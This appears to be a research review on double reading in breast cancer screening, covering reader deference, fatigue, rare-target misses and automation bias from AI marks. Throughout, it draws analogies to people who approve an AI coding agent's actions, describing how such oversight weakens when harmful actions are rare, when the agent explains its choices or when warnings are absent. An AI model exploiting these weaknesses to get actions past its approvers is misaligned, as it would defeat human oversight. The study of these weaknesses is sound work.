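A sensible second reader would give more weight to the first reader's decision to flag a mammogram than to a decision to pass it. Among the women studied by Quinn and colleagues, 1.7% had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the next screening round. The figure was 17% for women whom the first reader flagged for recall and 0.9% for those whom the first reader passed. Learning of a flag should therefore raise the second reader's estimate of the chance of cancer tenfold, while learning of a pass should only roughly halve an estimate that was already low.

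A written report may be more persuasive than a routine pass. *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* describes a patient whose chest X-rays were misread three times in a row, although they clearly showed a round structure. According to the paper, the first radiologist probably saw the structure and judged it unimportant, and the later ones were probably influenced by the earlier reports. This is a single case, and the later radiologists might have made the same mistake without reading those reports.

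*Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* recommends that radiologists examine the images and reach a diagnosis before they read earlier reports. It recommends that they still read those reports afterwards, because ignoring them can lead to errors.

An agent's request for approval resembles a first reader's decision of "normal", which had no measurable influence on English second readers. The English results therefore weaken the argument that approvers will miss harmful actions simply because they know the agent chose them. An approver who expects nearly every request to be harmless learns little from the fact that the agent made one.

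The comparison is less reassuring if the agent also explains why an action is safe, because an explanation written for one command is closer to the reports in the chest X-ray case than to a routine pass. English readers also have safeguards that most approvers lack. They must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and screening units can check their results against later diagnoses. Even if the agent's opinion had no influence, an approver might miss most harmful actions through, for example, haste or a lack of relevant information.

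The tendency towards recall matters for a different design, in which a model screens the agent's actions and passes suspicious ones to a person with a warning. That person would be like a second reader who sees that a colleague has flagged a case. If the English pattern held here, people would refuse some harmless actions that they would have allowed without the warning, and few systems have an arbitrator to correct those refusals.

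### Junior readers agree more with senior ones

To see how seniority affects agreement, de Vries and colleagues analysed 83,265 mammograms from the north-east of Scotland, where second readers can look at the first reader's opinion and identity. Eleven readers with one to 20 years of experience had read the mammograms. The researchers measured agreement for 81 pairings of a first and a second reader using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

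If neither reader influences the other, a junior and a senior reader should agree about as often whichever of them reads first. In Scotland, agreement was higher when the senior reader read first. The correlation between agreement and the second reader's advantage in experience was −0.40, so the difference in experience accounted for about 16% of the variation in agreement between pairings. For four of the ten readers who could be tested, agreement with the same partners also differed significantly depending on whether they read first or second.

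Cohen's kappa is a questionable measure here because it depends heavily on how often readers recall women, which makes comparisons between groups unreliable. Quinn and colleagues found almost the same kappa for first and later screens (61.6 and 61.8 on a scale of 100), although readers agreed on 93.6% of first screens and 97.2% of later ones. In Scotland, though, kappa was not significantly related to the pairings' recall rates, so this problem probably doesn't explain the seniority pattern. The 81 pairings are also weaker evidence than 81 independent pairs would be, because they are combinations of the same 11 people.

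Pairs of readers with greater agreement sent fewer cases to the arbitrator, about 36 fewer per 1,000 at a kappa of 0.8 than at 0.4. De Vries and colleagues found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but their data were very unlikely to show one, because the smallest pairing had read only 118 mammograms together, in which one cancer would be expected, and the study did not count interval cancers.

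The researchers suggest that newly qualified readers could start as informed second readers and learn from their colleagues' decisions. That may be good training, but a junior reader who defers to a senior one is a weak check on the senior reader's mistakes. A person approving an agent's commands could be a similarly weak check if they believe the agent knows more about programming than they do.

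### What the second reader adds

The 627 cancers that only second readers found in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* amount to about one for every 1,280 women screened.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* uses this kind of gain as a measure of quality. It sets the expected share of detected cancers flagged by only one of the two readers at about 10%, with 5% to 15% acceptable. The figure was about 12% at the centres Cooper and colleagues studied. A value outside the range may mean that a reader is missing cancers or that arbitrators are dismissing too many of them. A low value could also mean that second readers are copying the first, which a unit could not detect from agreement alone.

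The extra cancers that second readers found were less threatening on average. About 30.5% were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the cancers that first readers found. *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* by Yee gives further details from the English study.

| | Found by the first reader | Found only by the second reader |
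|---|---|---|
| Average size of invasive cancers | 16.7 mm | 14.2 mm |
| Invasive cancers of the lowest grade | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| Invasive cancers of the highest grade | 20.9% | 14.9% |
| DCIS of low grade | 8.9% | 17.0% |

This raises the objection that some of the gain is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery and other treatment she doesn't need. DCIS and low-grade tumours are more likely to be harmless, but a doctor cannot tell which ones are. The researchers say policymakers should weigh this harm before deciding whether a second reader is worthwhile.

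The objection probably applies to only part of the gain. About 70% of the extra cancers were invasive, and roughly one in seven of those had the highest grade. A smaller tumour may also be one that the second reader caught earlier. Interval cancers are better evidence. In three studies that the European Commission pooled, double reading with consensus or arbitration reduced interval cancers from about 220 to 172 per 100,000 women. However, those studies used film mammograms, and the Commission found no estimates of the effect on deaths. Its experts split almost evenly over whether the benefits were small (ten votes) or moderate (nine), and they recommended double reading only conditionally.

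## Whether readers tire: the English trial of reading order

A second reader adds most when the two readers miss different cancers, but tiredness could make them miss the same ones. In England, both readers normally go through a batch in the same order, so if concentration fades, both are tired when they reach the women at the end. The CO-OPS trial tested whether readers would find more cancers if one of them went through the batch in reverse.

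### Why reversing the order might help

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection as people spend longer on a monitoring task. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying it in 1943 to find out why airborne radar operators missed German submarines. He had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

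Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Observers may get worse at telling signals from noise, or they may need stronger evidence before they report a signal. They may also stop looking for a while, which would look like a mixture of the two in the data.

An example with invented numbers shows how reading order could matter. Suppose each reader misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 30% in the second half, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. If they start at the same end, 1% of cancers in the first half and 9% in the second are missed by both readers, an average of 5%. If they start at opposite ends, every woman gets one fresh reader and one tired one, and 3% of cancers are missed by both. Each reader misses 20% of cancers in either case, but starting at opposite ends reduces the number missed by both by two-fifths.

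Disagreements should rise too, because a fresh reader would flag some cancers that a tired colleague had missed. Arbitrators would then recall some of the women with those cancers.

### No more cancers found

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that ran for a year at each of 46 English centres. It covered 1,194,147 women, whose mammograms 360 readers examined in 37,688 batches. When a reader opened a new batch, the screening software randomly chose one of four arrangements: both readers forwards, both backwards, only the first backwards, or only the second backwards. Readers do not normally go through a batch backwards, so the researchers had both do so in some batches to prevent a reader who met a reversed batch from knowing whether the other reader's order was the same or different.

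| Share of women | Same order | Opposite order | 95% interval for the difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.87% | 0.88% | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% | −0.11 to 0.02 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Earlier records from eight centres had suggested that reversing the order might find one more cancer for every 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The confidence interval for detection ends just below that figure, so a benefit that large is unlikely. A smaller one remains possible, partly because about 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not get the planned reading.

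Reversal also made no difference for the first and last five women in each batch, where it should have helped most. Nor did it help at the 16 centres whose systems hid the first decision from the second reader. Second readers who could see that decision might have copied it whatever the order, which would have masked any benefit from reversal.

The most likely explanation is that readers did not get worse at detecting cancers partway through a batch, so there was no lapse for a colleague to make up for. After adjustment for the women's age and screening history, a first reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case as at the first, with a margin of error of about 6% either way. But the odds of recall were 11% lower at the 40th case.

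Reversing the order for one reader didn't change how often the two readers disagreed, though it might have been expected to if both flag more freely at the start of a batch. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this is because readers vary in what they find suspicious. If so, a colleague would clear most of the extra women whom a reader flags early on, wherever they came in the colleague's order.

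### Over longer sessions, readers became faster and stricter

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a vigilance decrement to appear, but many readers read several batches in a row. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's decision times to reconstruct these longer sessions, treating 20 minutes without a decision as a break. They analysed first readers' decisions for 1,069,566 women and counted interval cancers as missed.

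As readers worked through 200 consecutive cases, the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from about 74 seconds to 55. Some long readings raise the average; half of all readings took 36 seconds or less. Sensitivity did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that vigilance did not decline, and they recommend letting readers work through up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish.

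The evidence that detection held steady is weaker than this suggests, because the data rule out a collapse in detection but not a modest decline. The published estimate is that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional women. Compounded over 200 women, that is a fall of about 8%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers' decision threshold rose during a session, while their discrimination stayed the same. They measured the two separately:

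discrimination: d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. If readers only become stricter, c rises and d′ stays the same. The data broadly fit this pattern.

Readers who apply a stricter threshold for recall would normally miss more cancers. In the first session of the day, specificity rose from 95.3% in the first 30 cases to 96.5% after the 90th. First readers in this trial caught about 74% of cancers on average. If they began the day at that level and their ability to tell cancers from other cases (d′) did not change, their sensitivity would have fallen to about 69%, which is 6% fewer cancers found. The researchers argue that the loss was smaller, because English readers recall many women with only minimal signs, and a stricter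 reader stops recalling these women first. The margin of error is too wide to tell whether they are right.

The shorter reading times suggest that readers may also lower what psychologists call the quitting threshold, the point at which they stop searching an image and decide it is clear. An experienced reader often gets a useful impression of a mammogram at first glance, so a shorter search may reduce accuracy only slightly.

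### Could something else explain the pattern?

The women at the start of a batch might have differed from those at the end. The reversed batches made this easy to check, because the same women came early for one reader and late for the other. Recall rates and reading time fell as the session went on in both orders.

Readers who choose long sessions might also read faster and recall fewer cases than their colleagues. Recalls would then be rarer late in a session even if no reader changed during it. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis with several minimum session lengths and found the same decline each time. They had also excluded cases that readers took out of order, and adding them back made no difference.

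The effect of breaks is also consistent with a shifting threshold. Readers' initial recall rate was about 5% after a break of at least eight hours, but 4.7% when the analysis also included sessions after shorter breaks. A short break seems to reset the threshold only partly.

These checks don't account for readers choosing when to stop. Those who feel tired may take a break before they start missing cancers. The results therefore support letting readers set their own pace, but they don't show that a reader could safely examine 200 cases without being free to take breaks.

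Mammogram readers may have done better than radar operators partly because a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, whereas a radar signal disappears. In an airport experiment that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, 22 baggage screeners showed little decline at low or medium workloads but did decline when the workload was high. A permission prompt also waits for an answer, but in the 2026 test of a coding agent discussed later, people caught fewer harmful actions as the session went on.

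### A small fall in detection in Norway

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) covers 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists for 610,104 Norwegian women. It defines a session as a run of readings without a break of 15 minutes or more. The estimates in the table are adjusted for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists.

| Position in the session | Cancers flagged per 1,000 readings | Sensitivity | False alarms, share of readings |
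|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 4.0 | 88.6% | 5.4% |
| 100th | 3.8 | 86.9% | 4.6% |
| 200th | 3.6 | 84.8% | 3.9% |

At the 100th case, radiologists flagged 0.2 fewer cancers and raised 8 fewer false alarms per 1,000 readings than at the 10th. That is about 40 false alarms avoided for each cancer no longer flagged. In Norway, a flag only sends the case to a discussion between radiologists, who decide whether to recall the woman. Many of those false alarms would have ended there, which makes the trade less favourable. But the second radiologist may still flag a cancer that the first did not.

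The sensitivities are too high in absolute terms. The study left out interval cancers, so it counted a miss only if the other radiologist had flagged the cancer.

Radiologists also seem to have read some suspicious cases first. They flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions of a session, nearly twice the later rate, and 47.7 per 1,000 when they opened only a single case. Backmann and colleagues think that radiographers or first readers had sometimes warned the radiologists about these women. The researchers excluded the first three positions from their adjusted estimates. But if radiologists had also moved some obvious cancers up to, say, the tenth position, the cancers left for later would have been harder to see, and measured sensitivity would have fallen even if their performance had not changed.

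The Norwegian and English results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In Norway, the rate of flagged cancers fell by 10% between the 10th and 200th cases, while the English estimate works out to a fall of about 8% over 200 cases. Only the Norwegian fall is statistically significant. Readers in both countries also became faster and raised fewer false alarms. Together, the two sets of records make it likely that readers detect slightly fewer cancers as long sessions go on, and a stricter threshold for flagging cases would explain most of that loss.

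Neither study gives a clear limit on session length, though Backmann and colleagues suggest 60 to 70 cases. In breast MRI, where each scan contains more images, overall accuracy tended to worsen beyond 50 scans, according to *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*.

### Long shifts, night work and heavy workloads

Fatigue may build up over a whole shift even if it barely shows within one reading session. The largest study of this, *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018), used the 2015 records of a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. It found 4,294 major errors among 2.9 million examinations. These errors occurred nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between the 10th and 12th hours.

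They also report that radiologists read an average of 119 examinations on shifts with a major error, compared with 68 on shifts overall. A difference like this would arise even if heavy workloads did not make an error more likely on any given examination. A shift with 200 examinations has ten times as many chances of an error as a shift with 20, so busy shifts are over-represented among those with errors. With a mean of 68 examinations per shift and a standard deviation of 60, a constant error rate would produce an average of about 121 examinations on shifts with an error, very close to the reported 119.

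Error rates per examination avoid this problem. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) reports 643 errors in reading brain and spine scans at a US academic hospital. Radiologists made 1.34 errors per 1,000 examinations on shifts with up to 19 examinations, and 2.6 on shifts with 29 or more. The researchers chose the cutoffs that separated the groups most sharply, which exaggerates the difference, and they detected only a fraction of all errors. Still, the near doubling suggests that shift volume affects the error rate.

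*Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists examined bone X-rays once during the day and once after a night shift. Their accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.926 by day and 0.806 after the night shift. They also took longer after the night shift, 36 seconds per case compared with 25, according to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025). Mammogram readers sped up during a session, so the effect of reading through a session looks quite different from the effect of losing a night's sleep.

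Differences in everyday practice are smaller. Aquino and colleagues report major error rates of 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight for MRI and scans of blood vessels, but 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT. At the hospital described in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior staff corrected no more emergency reports from the night than from the day. Radiologists there had 24 hours of rest before a night shift and wrote about 20 reports an hour at night, compared with 26 by day.

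### Do enforced breaks help?

Digital breast tomosynthesis produces a stack of thin slices through the breast and takes longer to read than a mammogram. In *Take a break* (Partridge, Taib and colleagues, 2023), 45 English readers examined 40 tomosynthesis cases in just under two hours. Readers at the first three hospitals took a break every 40 minutes. The researchers allowed no breaks at the other three, but one reader there needed one, so they counted that reader in the break group.

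Self-rated fatigue rose by 33 points on a 100-point scale among readers who took a break and by 44 points among those who didn't. Readers without a break also blinked more slowly as the session went on, a sign of fatigue. But accuracy was 87% in both groups.

The study was too small to rule out a benefit from taking a break. Without a break, readers' median sensitivity was 100% in the first 20 cases and 90% in the last 20. With a break, it stayed at 92%. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and with only 19 cancers in the set, it amounts to about one cancer per reader. The groups also came from different hospitals, so the breaks were not the only difference between them.

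Nearly half the cases in this test had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 women screened in England. Readers are likely to search more carefully when they expect cancer in every other case than when they expect it once in several batches.

### Rare cancers are easier to miss

When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in 100 did. People searching for rare targets want stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of these misses to people's attention drifting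 from the task.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening work of a large US hospital, slowly enough that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of all mammograms. Each added case went to one of 14 radiologists, and none of them reported noticing that a case was not a real patient's. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists each read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours.

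| | In normal screening | In the test session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

In normal screening, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of those, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So all 15 were visible to radiologists from the same group.

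A lower threshold probably explains only part of the improvement. If the radiologists' discrimination had stayed the same, raising the false alarm rate from 20% to 27% should have cut misses from 30% to about 23%, but they fell to 12%. The readers may also have searched for longer. Chance could have contributed as well, since there were only 50 cancers and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

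The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the test session, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, so it cannot easily explain why they missed fewer cancers there.

The prevalence effect could also help explain the changes during a long session. After dozens of normal mammograms, a reader may expect the next to be normal too. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues model both effects the same way, with a higher threshold for flagging and a lower one for ending the search.

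Adding a second person may not solve this problem, because cancer is just as rare for them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that having two searchers reduced the effect in some laboratory studies but not in others. In the paper's own experiments, students caught more rare targets when the researchers added known targets and pointed them out after each answer. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. The benefit depended on how closely the added targets resembled the real ones, so practice on one kind of target did little to help students find another.

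If people who approve an agent's actions behave in the same way, they would become a weaker check as the agent became safer. As harmful actions became rarer, approvers would look at each action more briefly, require stronger evidence before refusing, and miss a larger share of the harmful ones.

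## Second readers who see an AI system's marks

An AI system that reads mammograms usually marks the spots it rates as suspicious, so a radiologist who reads after it sees more than "recall" or "normal". The radiologist may accept a wrong suggestion, either by recalling a woman because of a false mark or by passing a cancer that the system left unmarked. The radiologist may also reject a correct suggestion, for instance by dismissing a mark on a real tumour. Measures that reduce the first kind of error can easily make the second more common.

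### The Strasbourg experiment

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Strasbourg with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system, Breast-SlimView, first marked everything they found suspicious. Four other radiologists then served as second readers. They saw the first reader's marks from the start and could validate a mark, dismiss it or add a new one. There was no arbitration, so their decision was final, like that of a person who approves an AI agent's actions.

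For each second reader, a random draw determined which women's marks came from the AI system and which came from one of the five radiologists. Another draw determined whether the second reader learned the source. All marks appeared as plain boxes, whatever their source. The second readers each examined both breasts of all 220 women, for a total of 1,760 double readings. The researchers' affiliations include Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI system.

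| First reader's result | Readings | What the second reader changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 recovered | 38% |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 removed | 49% |
| Correctly marked cancer | 316 | 13 dismissed | 4% |
| Healthy breast, correctly unmarked | 998 | 55 new false alarms | 6% |

The conditional catch rate for missed cancers was therefore 38%. All the Strasbourg cancers had been detected at screening, so the fairest comparison is with the rough 68% for visible cancers in the large Dutch series. The first reader's marks may have made the second readers less likely to catch the cancers it missed. The experiment can't confirm this, because no group read without marks and the readers lacked the earlier mammograms that screening staff normally use for comparison.

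Second readers recovered 20 cancers and added 55 false alarms, or fewer than three per recovered cancer. That ratio depends on the test set, in which about one breast in five had cancer. At a prevalence of 0.6%, which the researchers use to approximate ordinary screening, the same behaviour would add about 120 false alarms per recovered cancer, compared with 6.5 in the Dutch series. Readers would be very unlikely to act that way in a real programme, so the comparisons within the experiment are more informative than the absolute rates.

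The published figures also contain some inconsistencies, so the catch rates are approximate. The agreement rate between first and second readers is 84.0% in the paper's table but 86.6% in its text. In the table, first readers raised false alarms in 28% of healthy breasts, though an even mix of the AI system and the radiologists should give about 22%.

### Wrong marks overturned, and some right ones

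| First reader | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity after second reader | Specificity alone | Specificity after second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| AI system | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |

After a radiologist had checked the AI system's marks, the final decisions had a sensitivity of 85.2% and a specificity of 79.5%. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives these figures as the system's own. On its own, the system raised false alarms in 28.5% of healthy breasts. Second readers removed many of these false alarms, but final decisions were correct less often when the first reader was the AI system (80.8%) than when it was a radiologist (85.0%).

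Second readers overturned the AI system's errors more readily than their colleagues' errors. After adjusting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the marks came from the AI system rather than a colleague (odds ratio 2.14, margin of error 1.45 to 3.15). Most of this advantage came from second readers removing false alarms.

Sossavi and colleagues take the result as a sign of closer scrutiny, but the system's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. Second readers removed 63% of its false marks on macrocalcifications, which are coarse calcium deposits and usually harmless. They removed 46% of those on finer deposits and 21% of those on benign masses, which look more like tumours.

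Second readers dismissed 13 correct marks, all of them made by the AI system rather than by colleagues. If the system made about half of the 316 correct marks, second readers dismissed roughly one in 12 of its correct marks. Open distrust of AI is unlikely to be the main reason, because the source was hidden for six of the 13 dismissals, though readers might have guessed it from the number of marks.

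The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. The researchers suspect that the many false marks tired readers, or that some boxes fitted the tumour badly. In one woman, the system marked a tumour in the right breast and a harmless spot in the left, and the second reader dismissed the tumour. Arbitration panels also overrule correct AI recalls. An agent that raises many needless warnings could likewise lead its approver to dismiss an important one.

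### Does it help to know the source?

The paper reports a correction rate of 19.1% when second readers knew the source of the marks and 13.6% when they didn't. These seem to be shares of all readings, because the published rates and test statistic fit 84 and 60 corrections in 440 readings each, if one reading covers both of a woman's breasts. The share of first readers' errors that second readers corrected was higher, at 213 of the 446 in the table, or 48%. Knowing the source led to about five more corrections for every 100 readings, most of which may have had no error to correct.

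The abstract also attributes the increase to knowing that the first reader was an AI system. But the two groups of 440 readings together include all 880 (four readers for each of 220 women), whether an AI system or a colleague made the marks. The comparison therefore includes second readers who learned that the marks were a colleague's.

With that qualification, disclosure seems to have helped. The odds of a correct final decision were 42% higher when readers knew the source (margin of error 14% to 78%). They dismissed seven correct AI marks when they knew the source and six when they didn't. Disclosure thus appears to have led readers to accept fewer wrong suggestions without much changing how often they dismissed correct ones, though 13 dismissals are too few to be sure.

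A likely reason is that the second readers knew what to expect from the system. Before the experiment, they had all received a one-page summary of its accuracy and common failures. Such a summary is of little use to a reader who doesn't know whether the marks came from the system. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also notes that what people hear about a detection aid affects how much they over-rely on it. Someone who approves an agent's commands knows that a machine wrote them, but rarely has a comparable list of the agent's usual mistakes.

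### How strongly a wrong suggestion pulls

In an earlier experiment, radiologists were much less sceptical. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms in BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

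| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

These drops overstate the danger in ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated and that the first ten suggestions served to establish its credibility. The two percentages for each group also come from different mammograms, and some of the 12 with wrong suggestions might have been hard to rate correctly even without any suggestion.

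A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), avoids that last problem by using the same mammograms twice. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme judged 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with marks from a commercial system. The set included 14 cancers that the system had missed and 14 mammograms of healthy women that it had wrongly marked.

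The readers' median sensitivity for the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten of the 14 to between five and six. But specificity for the 14 healthy women rose from 21% to 39%, so readers raised fewer false alarms when they saw the system's false marks than when they didn't.

Readers may have required stronger evidence in the second round before calling any case positive. By a rough calculation, a shift in threshold large enough to explain the gain in specificity would lower sensitivity from 71% to about 51%. The further drop to 39% would then come from something specific to the unmarked cancers, most plausibly that seeing no mark reassured readers.

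Where readers looked could explain part of the drop in detection. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on mammograms with missed cancers, 0.44 times a second with AI compared with 0.47 without it. Such a small change could hardly halve detection by itself. But *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that readers with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Their overall accuracy improved, but a cancer that the system doesn't mark may lie in the area they now examine less.

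False marks can still mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI system marked something harmless, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as entirely normal fell from 63% to 23%. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and did not change for very experienced ones.

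One remedy is to lower the AI system's threshold so that it leaves fewer cancers unmarked. The NHS study's researchers recommend this because readers can dismiss false marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They add that the number of marks should not rise, since readers took 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none. The Strasbourg dismissals suggest that extra marks may also lead readers to reject correct ones. Without a better system, it is hard to avoid both unmarked cancers and extra marks.

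Showing the system's confidence might help readers judge its marks. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has proposed displaying a probability with each output and making readers feel accountable for their own decisions. AuntMinnie describes one healthy woman in the NHS study whose mammogram had three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged a spot on it without AI, but only two did with the marks. The low scores may have reassured them, but a low score on a real tumour could also reassure readers.

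When an automated permission check warns people about some of an agent's actions, approvers may treat the absence of a warning as evidence that an action is safe, and look at it less closely than they would have with no check at all. These readers ran the same risk with cancers that the AI system hadn't marked.

### Answering before seeing the machine's output

People might be less swayed by a suggestion if they record their own answer first. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's output together with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers, which they could revise after seeing the output.

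The radiologists who saw the system's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The system flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. This cut-off allows a test of anchoring, because findings just above it should look much like those just below it, apart from the flag. Among radiologists who saw the flags from the start, the share reporting a finding rose from 20% just below the cut-off to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25% to 40%. Most of that smaller rise must reflect differences between the findings, because these radiologists hardly ever changed an answer.

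Readers who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the system. Answering first therefore protected them from wrong suggestions largely because it led them to ignore suggestions altogether. The researchers compared accuracy for the findings on which radiologists normally agree.

| Accuracy of the final answer | Saw the output at once | Answered first |
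|---|---|---|
| When the AI system was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| When the AI system was right | 96% | 94% |

At these rates, answering first would raise overall accuracy only if the system was wrong more than a third of the time, and it was wrong on about 6% of all findings. With so few radiologists, though, both differences could be due to chance. When the system was right, radiologists who answered first were less accurate because they raised more false alarms on findings it had correctly left unflagged (6% against 4%). They did not miss more of the findings it had correctly flagged. Someone approving an AI agent's actions might accept a few more needless refusals to stop one more harmful action.

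The extra step added no measurable time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But radiologists who answered first found the system useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Answering first also made less difference for conditions that needed immediate care. The two groups reported nearly the same share of those flagged findings (65% and 67%), perhaps because radiologists check them carefully in any case.

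In a 2026 study of mammograms, answering before seeing the AI's advice gave radiologists almost no protection against wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI advice, and that the researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the advice by one BI-RADS category. When the wrong advice came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases. When it came after their own answer, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180.

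The study is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. It also counts different things in the two groups. Some of the 65 errors could have happened without any advice, whereas the 61 were all correct answers that radiologists changed to wrong ones because of the advice. The advice may therefore have been at least as harmful when it came second. These radiologists revised their answers far more often than the veterinary radiologists did, possibly because changing an answer by one category feels like a small concession.

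Larger experiments do show an effect of order. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) studied 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians who used an AI system to diagnose skin conditions. Both groups deferred to the system more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

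People who answer before seeing an AI system's output can still be misled by it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays and then saw an AI system's feedback on the same images. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the feedback was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these readers clearly used the system's output after committing to an answer.

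The value of answering first also depends on whether the clinician or the system is more often right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked 70 clinicians to work through written cases with a system built on GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85% when the system gave its analysis first, 82% when they answered first and 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher when the system went first (margin of error 1 to 16). The system alone scored at least as well as the clinicians who used it, so following it usually helped.

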